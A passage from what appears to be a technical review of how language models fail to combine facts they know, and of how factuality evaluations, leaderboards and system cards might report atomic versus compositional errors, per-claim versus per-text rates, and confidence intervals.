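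Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, still answered many of these questions correctly after failing the first part. Such cases made up 7% of its correct answers when everything was in English, and 33% when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language. They don't seem to be lucky guesses, because when Meng and colleagues measured how much each document contributed to the answer, the first one accounted for at least a third of the total. The model apparently used information that it could not produce when asked for it directly.

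The same experiment suggests that most wrong combined answers come from an error in at least one part. When Gemma's combined answer was wrong, it had answered both parts correctly in only 3% to 18% of cases, depending on the languages.

### Were the premises there?

Sakhawat and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the order of events in stories. Their models had already classified how every pair of events relates in time, so separate questions were unnecessary. For each wrong relation, the researchers looked for a third event that would have settled it. Suppose a model correctly places Parliament's declaration that Mary I was illegitimate before its restoration of her to the succession, and the restoration before her accession. If the model also places her accession before the declaration, it had the premises but failed to combine them.

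Such cases were rare, making up 4.4% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's errors on events mentioned two or more sentences apart and at most 2.8% of the other models' errors. Two other relations were enough to derive 88.7% of the reference answers, so a shortage of premises in the stories doesn't explain why such cases were rare. Models had the premises right for 66% to 78% of the relations they got right, but for only 1% to 4% of those they got wrong.

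However, these errors include relations that a model left blank, mostly because of malformed table rows. Such a row usually removes the premises along with the conclusion. DeepSeek left 40% of all pairs blank and got about 15% wrong. If none of its blanks counted as failed combinations, failed combinations would make up about 16% of its wrong answers, compared with 4.4% of its errors when blanks are included. This estimate is rough because blanks may be more or less common among the distant pairs, but failed combinations would still be a minority.

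The test can also misclassify a failed combination as a missing fact. If a model combines two clues wrongly and puts an event in the wrong place, it may get all the relations involving that event wrong, and the premises then appear to be missing. Sakhawat and colleagues found that errors cluster around particular events, which either cause could explain.

### Facts that a model can report but not use

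*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* finds many more failed combinations, in models that read images. Each model had to count objects in a scene and then work out the count after two changes described in text. In a separate request, the model had to give only the initial count. In a third, it received the correct initial count and had to work out the result. The table covers 160 sequences for each of three sizes of Qwen3.5.

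| Model | Initial count right | Final answer wrong despite that | Of those, right once given the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 104 | 64 (62%) | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96 | 11 (11%) | 11 |

The two larger models carried out the changes without mistakes when they received the initial count and the changes as symbols. They could therefore do each part separately, but they often failed when they had to do both.

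The largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, did well on counts but badly on spatial relations. In 47 scenes, the task was to determine how the relation between two objects changed with the viewpoint. The model reported the initial relation correctly in 41 scenes and the final one in only 4, so in at least 37 scenes it got the initial relation right and the final one wrong. Stating the initial relation in the prompt raised its score to 47 out of 47. When the prompt contained the same word but marked it as irrelevant, the score was 14, so the benefit came mainly from telling the model what to do with the relation.

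Some of these failures may not be failures of combination. A model that counts five chairs when asked only to count may count four when the request also describes two changes. It then lacks the right fact when it needs it, even though it can report that fact in another conversation. Any test that checks the fact and the combination in separate requests has this weakness.

In training experiments, researchers know the model has the facts because they trained it on them. For *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts in two-hop questions. The models later answered new two-hop questions correctly if the second fact had appeared as a second hop in training; otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training lasted.

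Zhang and colleagues attribute this to which layers store the fact. To answer "When is X's friend's birthday?", the lower layers first identify the friend, and the upper layers then have to look up the birthday. But when the model learned that birthday as a single fact, it stored the date in its lower layers, and its upper layers learned only to output it. The second step therefore can't retrieve it. Sending the internal state through the same layers a second time largely removed the problem.

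Other training studies also find that storing facts is not enough to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) uses questions like the one about the friend's birthday, covering 100,000 people. Its baseline models answered 97% of single questions about a held-out group correctly, but accuracy on combined questions about the same group was very low in most settings, even when both single answers were right. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned through additional training without writing out the steps. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, possibly because the real one had already appeared in many combinations in their earlier training.

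### Combining with "neither"

*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) studies multiple-choice questions in which each option joins two answers. For "What would you use to write on a whiteboard?", one option is "a marker and chalk", which is wrong because chalk doesn't work on a whiteboard. Other options use "or" or "neither ... nor".

They tested Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. In the first, the model was asked for the right option. In the second, it judged only single answers, and a program combined those judgments using the rules for "and", "or" and "neither" to choose the one option that must be right. The table shows macro-F1 scores (in percent) on questions about a given passage.

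| Word joining the answers | Model asked to think step by step | Single judgments combined by a program |
|---|---|---|
| And | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| Or | 65.2 | 82.2 |
| Neither/nor | 14.5 | 73.4 |
| Mixed | 39.2 | 72.1 |

On "neither" questions, the model scored well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. It seems to have ignored the word "neither" and chosen answers that fit the rest of the question. On a second set of questions, which test common sense, the score for "neither" rose from 13.9 to 76.8, so the model evidently had much of the knowledge it needed.

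Some of this gain comes not from better combination but from two other advantages. The program uses the fact that exactly one option is right, and its scores are adjusted on training data. But simpler ways of combining the same single judgments scored only 2.5 to 3.6 points lower than the program, so these advantages account for little of the gain.

Once the program does the combining, every remaining error comes from wrong individual answers. Junias and Pacheco confirm that the program makes no mistakes when those answers are correct, which follows from its design. The model got about 83% of the individual answers right, and the program chose the right option in 72% to 76% of questions. Under direct prompting, the model's errors were mostly failed combinations, and atomic errors became the main problem only after the program had removed those.

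### Predicting which combinations fail

If apparent failures of combination were only unlucky slips, nobody could predict them from the parts. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, show that one can, at least on average. A model represents each question internally as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Two directions at right angles don't disturb each other, but two that nearly coincide are hard to keep apart. For a two-hop question, the measure of interference is

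$$\text{CI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\cos(a_f, a_g)|,$$

where $a_f$ is the direction for the first single question (the author of *1984*) and $a_g$ the direction for the second (Orwell's birth year). It is 0 at right angles and 0.5 when the directions coincide. Calculating it doesn't require asking the combined question.

Lu and colleagues used Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions and kept only those for which the model got both parts right. They grouped the questions for Llama-3.2-3B by interference and found that accuracy fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups. The same was true of two other models. Interference also predicted individual failures better than chance, which matters because grouping questions makes a correlation look stronger. These results do not prove that interference causes the failures, because questions with similar directions may be hard for another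 reason.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Where the model finds the facts | Does it reason before answering? | Failed combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | Mostly its memory | Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 18–74% of cases with every part right |
| *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (counts) | An image | No | 11–62% of cases with the initial count right |
| Meng and colleagues | Documents in the prompt | No | 3–18% of wrong answers |
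| Sakhawat and colleagues | A story in the prompt | Yes, except Mistral-Nemo | At most 4.4% of wrong or blank answers |

Part of the disagreement comes from the denominators. Suppose a model fails to combine 22% of the pairs of facts it knows. If it knows each fact 95% of the time, about two thirds of its wrong answers are failed combinations. If it knows each fact 50% of the time, only 7% are. The capital of a country is an easy fact, but the order of two events in a long story with flashbacks is hard to work out. A study that uses hard facts will therefore trace most errors to the individual facts, even if the model is just as bad at combining them as it is at combining easy ones.

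Reasoning before answering probably accounts for some of the rest. Most of the models in the temporal study could reason first, while the image models had reasoning switched off. The drop from 49% to 18% between GPT-4o and o4-mini is consistent with this, although the two models differ in other respects. The explanation from Zhang and colleagues suggests why reasoning would help. Once a model has written "George Orwell", the name becomes part of its input text, and its lower layers can look up the birth year as they would for a single question.

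It may also matter whether the facts are in the prompt or in the model's memory. The training experiments show how a memorized fact can be unavailable for the second step, which should not happen if the fact is in the prompt. But the image models failed even when they were given the evidence. None of these studies changed only the location of the facts, so there is too little evidence to say how much location matters.

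### Choosing a repair

When a model lacks a fact, developers can give it a source that contains the fact or switch to a larger model that has stored it. If a model knows the facts but fails to combine them, the more obvious remedy is to change how it uses them.

Dividing the question is the simplest such change. Meng and colleagues took the cases in which Gemma answered both sub-questions correctly but got the full question wrong, and gave it the sub-questions in stages. The average overlap between its answers and the correct ones (token-level F1) rose from 7% to 40%. Telling it to think step by step helped less. The sub-questions came from the dataset, but in ordinary use someone has to write them. When the answers combine by a fixed rule, such as "neither" or a count after two changes, a program can combine them.

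A model that answers correctly once it is given a fact did not necessarily lack that fact. Supplying the initial count repaired 104 sequences for Qwen3.5-9B, but in 50 of them the model had reported that count correctly when asked for it separately. This is another reason for caution about HAD's inference errors, which its detector found more easily with a Wikipedia passage. The passage may have supplied missing facts or made known facts easier to use.

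The separate questions are a better guide, provided the model answers them under the same conditions as the original task, including search access and reasoning setting. For a research agent's conclusion, this means asking about each finding with the agent's sources in the prompt.

The test also works for a false connection in a text if the evaluator asks about the connection rather than the facts. In the sentence about Mount Fuji and Tokyo, the model stated both facts correctly, so the evaluator can ask whether the height of a mountain explains the population of a city 100 kilometres away. If the model answers no, it had the knowledge to avoid the "because" but did not use it, so giving it another source about Tokyo is unlikely to prevent the error.

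## Reporting results by error type

Most reports of factual accuracy give one number for all claims. Suppose two systems each make 90 atomic and 10 compositional claims. System A gets 5 of each kind wrong, while System B gets 10 atomic claims wrong and no compositional ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims correct | 85 of 90 (94%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| Compositional claims correct | 5 of 10 (50%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
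| All claims correct | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

Both score 90%, although half of System A's compositional claims are false and all of System B's are true. This can happen because the aggregate score is a weighted average. If $w$ is the share of claims that are compositional, and $A$ and $C$ are the accuracies on atomic and compositional claims,

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,A + w\,C.$$

With $w = 0.1$, getting every compositional claim wrong rather than right lowers the overall score by only 10 percentage points, so a score of 90% is compatible with any compositional accuracy from 0% to 100%. With a score of 95%, compositional accuracy could still be as low as 50%.

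Relations can count for even less of the score in real answers. In the annotation study behind VeriFact, Liu and colleagues counted 24.5 extracted facts per answer and 1.24 missing relations of time or contingency. If an evaluator adds those relations to the list, they make up 4.8% of it. A model could then get all of them wrong and lose less than 5 points, and it would lose nothing if the splitter never restored them. The true share of relations is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 24.5 extracted facts may also state relations.

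### Errors per claim and errors per text

A low error rate per claim can still mean that most texts contain an error. If each claim is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a text with $n$ claims has at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At 4% per claim, this is 34% for a text with 10 claims, 71% for one with 30 and 91% for one with 60.

The same arithmetic makes rare compositional errors more visible. If a model gets 20% of its relations wrong and its answers have the VeriFact proportions, the errors lower its aggregate score by about 1 point, but more than a fifth of its answers contain a false relation.

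The more useful error rate depends on how people use the text. The rate per claim suits someone who looks up a single fact. A patient who acts on a whole summary needs to know how often summaries contain a serious error, and the rate per text is closer to that.

### AI-written health conclusions

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* reports both rates. Its questions come from Cochrane reviews, which collect and assess the studies on a medical question. Each agent writes a one-paragraph conclusion, a pipeline splits it into atomic facts, and GPT-5.4 mini labels each fact as supported, contradicted or not supported by the review's abstract and plain-language summary. The main comparison uses 268 reviews published after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models compared.

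An agent with web access can find the Cochrane review and copy its answer. The study therefore also tests agents in a *clean room*, which filters out Cochrane pages, pages that match the review's title, and search results dated after the review. The table compares the two settings for four systems.

| System | Setting | Facts per conclusion | Facts contradicted | Conclusions with a contradicted fact |
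|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Open web | 34.2 | 3.6% | 55.2% |
| o3-deep-research | Clean room | 29.9 | 6.3% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | Open web | 53.6 | 4.3% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Clean room | 53.1 | 4.5% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Open web | 19.4 | 6.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Clean room | 19.8 | 6.3% | 61.2% |
| DR Tulu | Open web | 21.3 | 4.3% | 47.8% |
| DR Tulu | Clean room | 15.7 | 5.3% | 44.8% |

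More than half of o3-deep-research's conclusions contradicted the reference review at least once, even on the open web, where the model could read that review. If errors had occurred independently at the model's error rate, they would have affected 71% of conclusions on the open web and 86% in the clean room. The observed shares are lower partly because conclusions vary in length, and probably also because contradictions cluster in the same conclusions. Conclusions with at least one contradiction had an average of 2.2 contradicted facts on the open web and 2.6 in the clean room.

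Systems can rank differently on the two rates. In the clean room, GPT-5.1 had a lower share of contradicted facts than DR Tulu, a small open research agent, but a much higher share of affected conclusions, because it wrote more than three times as many facts. DR Tulu's two rates also moved in opposite directions between the settings. Its lower share of affected conclusions doesn't make it the better system, because its clean-room conclusions covered only 15% of the facts in the reference conclusions, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1. A rate per text should therefore be reported with a measure of coverage.

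The study's precision score multiplies the share of supported facts by one minus the share of contradicted facts, but this penalty for contradictions is small. For all of o3-deep-research's open-web facts together, the formula gives 60.9% × 96.4% = 58.7%. The penalty lowers the score by about 2 points, although 55% of the conclusions in this setting contain a contradiction.

Products already in use had similar problems on the open web. In all, 50.8% of conclusions from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, and 56.3% of those from Google AI Overview contained at least one contradicted fact. For seven newer models, the study's September 2026 table gives only clean-room precision, recall and F1 on 185 reviews, which can't show whether these models contradict the reviews less often. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1, at 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The reviews' own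 conclusions scored 0.95 when graded by the same pipeline, so the pipeline accounts for little of the shortfall.

The contradiction rates depend on a judge that the study tested on only 19 contradicted facts. Two doctors labeled 129 facts and agreed on 69% of them (kappa 0.52), and a third doctor settled the disagreements. Even if the judge wrongly flagged none of the 110 facts that were not contradicted, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, close to the whole contradiction rate for o3-deep-research on the open web. False alarms have a larger effect on rates per text. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would report a contradiction in 29% of conclusions that contain 34 facts and no errors.

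The rates could also be too low. In their final labels, the doctors marked 15% of the facts in their sample as contradicted, well above the judge's rate for any system. This may be because their instructions counted overgeneralization as a contradiction, while the published, shortened version of the judge's prompt mentions only conflicting information. The gap could also be due to chance, since the sample came from only 13 conclusions.

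The label "contradicted" also covers both atomic and compositional errors. A manual reading of 30 conclusions found that agents commonly reversed the direction of an effect, misstated how certain the evidence was, or merged the findings for separate outcomes into one broad claim. In one reversal, o3-deep-research wrote that early open surgery for bleeding in the brain did not significantly improve survival or recovery, but according to the review, it may improve both. The study does not report how often each type of failure occurred, so the share of compositional errors is unknown.

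### The case against finer types

Splitting errors into types leaves fewer errors in each. If a system makes 10 errors of one type in 500 claims, its rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. This is the Wilson interval, which works better for small counts than the usual plus-or-minus formula:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

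where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of claims and $z = 1.96$. For a second system with 15 errors, the interval is 1.8% to 4.9%, so the data barely distinguish the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 2% and 3%, an evaluator would need about 3,800 claims from each system. The compositional accuracies in the opening example are uncertain too, with intervals of 24% to 76% for System A and 72% to 100% for System B.

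The intervals are even wider when errors cluster within texts. With $m$ claims per text and a correlation $\rho$ between errors in the same text, a sample of $n$ claims gives about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent claims. For texts of 30 claims and a correlation of 0.05, 500 claims are equivalent to about 204 independent claims, and the interval around 2% becomes 0.8% to 5.0%. Evaluators can avoid estimating the correlation by repeatedly resampling whole texts and recalculating the rate each time.

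Finer labels are also less reliable, as the lower agreement on error types in FRANK showed. Discussion can help annotators agree. The doctors in the health study talked through their disagreements after the first batch, and their kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.57 on the next. Unreliable labels distort the measured rates of rare error types the most, because false alarms can outnumber real errors. If 2% of compositional claims are wrong, and a verifier catches 90% of those but also rejects 2% of the correct ones, it will report an error rate of 3.8%, and more than half of the errors it reports will be false alarms.

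Some breakdowns repeat the same information. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a leaderboard for factual recall, compares scores on its public and private questions. The two scores correlate at 0.991 across 86 models. The comparison helps check whether models have learned the public questions, but readers would get almost no new information from separate rankings for the two sets.

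Atomic and compositional error rates tend to rise together, partly because a compositional claim is false if any of its facts is false. If a model gets 90% of its facts right and never joins them wrongly, 19% of its claims that combine two independent facts will still be false. An evaluator who counts these as compositional errors counts the atomic errors twice. A more informative compositional error rate includes only claims whose facts are all true and measures the share that join those facts wrongly.

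*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, avoids another form of double counting by deducting points only once when several claims are wrong because of the same error. For example, a wrong revenue figure may also make a growth rate and a comparison with a competitor wrong, but the benchmark counts all three as one mistake.

The doctors needed about 6 minutes to label each fact by hand, so 129 facts took each of them about 13 hours and yielded only 19 contradictions. At that rate, finding 100 contradictions would take each doctor about 68 hours. Using a model to check facts for precision is far cheaper, at about a third of a cent per fact, but someone still has to validate the model on each type of error.

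Fixed categories may also be the wrong format. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) argues that existing ways of representing errors capture only some of them and are often vague, and instead describes each error in free text. An editor learns more from a description such as "the report says surgery has no benefit, but the review says it may reduce deaths" than from the label "predicate error". But to compare systems, someone still has to sort the descriptions into groups. A practical compromise is to write a description for every error but publish counts for only a few broad categories.

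### When a breakdown is worth reporting

Breaking results down by error type is worth the extra work if it changes a decision. It can change which model someone chooses, as D-FActScore did for biographies by ranking Tulu above Llama. If the models rank in the same order on every error type, one score is enough to choose between them.

Developers may still need the error types to choose a repair. Of 20 logs from the health study, 18 had failures in synthesis, such as overstating uncertain evidence, and only 6 had failures in finding or choosing sources; some had both. Better search alone would probably leave most of the affected conclusions faulty. Although 20 logs is a small sample, the 95% interval for synthesis failures, 70% to 97%, is narrow enough to guide the choice of repair.

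Errors can also differ in the risk they pose to the reader. A conclusion would typically have about 34 facts, so the false statement about brain surgery lowers the share of correct facts by only about 3 percentage points, but it could change a decision about treatment. *AgenticFinBench* deducts points according to severity: 3 for an error that does not weaken what the question asks for, 12 for one that weakens a substantive fact or comparison, and 25 for one that reverses the main conclusion or breaks a key calculation.

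*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) also finds that pooled scores change little when answers contain serious errors. It compares three versions of each answer: a normal one, one missing key information, and one with key information wrong. On a measure that pools all expected information, the three versions scored within 6% of one another for open-ended questions and within 9% for questions with a single answer. A measure restricted to vital information separated the normal answers from the faulty ones by 15% on the single-answer questions. Measures of the whole response indicated the errors best.

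Severity and type need separate labels. A wrong dose, which is an atomic error, is far more dangerous than a reversed sequence of two minor events, which is a compositional one. An evaluator with time for only one extra label should choose severity if the report is for users and type if it is for developers.

### What leaderboards and system cards report

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy, a "hallucination rate" and a net score that adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does neither for refusals. In October 2026, a different model led on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54).

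The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out the correct answers:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

In a commentary on GPT-5.5, karozieminski quotes an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% from a leaderboard. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. A report that gave only the 86% could lead readers to think that the model answered at most 14% of questions correctly.

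Artificial Analysis breaks the net scores down by subject, such as law and health, and by programming language for software questions. These breakdowns show where a model is weak, but not whether its errors came from missing facts or from combining facts wrongly.

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's safety and behavior, vary in how much they cover factuality. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) has an honesty section covering human feedback, factual questions, multilingual factual honesty and false premises. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that the later Claude Mythos Preview scored 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points on matters such as cyber capabilities, alignment and monitoring, none of which gives a factuality result.

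OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.2 reported errors both per claim and per response. It found that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. This is a good example for other cards, although the two figures also differ in which errors they count.

These scores and headings group results by subject, language or kind of question, but none separates compositional errors from atomic ones. Research benchmarks such as InFi-Check make that distinction, but their results rarely appear beside the scores people use to choose a model.

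### A reporting template

A useful report can still fit in one table. The example below uses invented numbers for one system.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Texts | 80 answers to health questions; 4 further prompts declined |
| Claims | 1,960 atomic and 112 compositional, after removing duplicates |
| Knowledge source | Named collection of reviews, with the date of the copy |
| Verifier | Model version, prompt and number of passages per claim |
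| Atomic claims contradicted | 98 of 1,960: 5.0% (4.1–6.1%) |
| Atomic claims undecided | 120 of 1,960: 6.1% (5.1–7.3%) |
| False connections between true facts | 10 of 100: 10% (5.5–17.4%) |
| Undecided connections between true facts | 15 of 100: 15% (9.3–23.3%) |
| Compositional claims excluded because a fact failed | 12 |
| Texts with any contradicted claim | 52 of 80: 65% (54–75%) |
| Texts with a false connection | 9 of 80: 11% (6–20%) |
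| Agreement between two annotators | Kappa of 0.70 for whether a claim is wrong, 0.50 for atomic or compositional |
| Correct claims wrongly rejected by the verifier | 3 of 100 atomic, 9 of 100 compositional |

The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals. They are probably too narrow for the claim counts, so a real report should resample texts instead. Undecided claims need their own rows because false causal claims often end up there. Duplicates matter because a model can raise its score by repeating true claims. Like Min and colleagues, Amatya and colleagues ask for claim counts and abstention rates, and they add scores that account for relevance. They also warn that automatic relevance filters need checking. Their filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

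The verifier belongs in the table because the score depends on it. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) adds increasing numbers of errors to answers and checks whether the scores fall. With a small Gemma 3 model as the judge, the correlation between the amount of error and the score was −0.63, where −1 would be ideal. With a larger Gemma 3 model combined with a language inference model, it was −0.82. The two setups differ in both size and method, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

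To collect 100 usable compositional claims at VeriFact's rate of 1.24 missing relations per answer, an evaluator needs about 80 answers, which contain roughly 2,000 claims in total. If two people each spend 6 minutes on every claim, checking them all by hand takes 400 person-hours, while checking only the 100 relations takes 20. Checking every relation and only a random sample of the atomic claims is therefore more efficient. To calculate an aggregate score, the evaluator must then weight each type by its share of the full text, or the overrepresented relations will distort the result.
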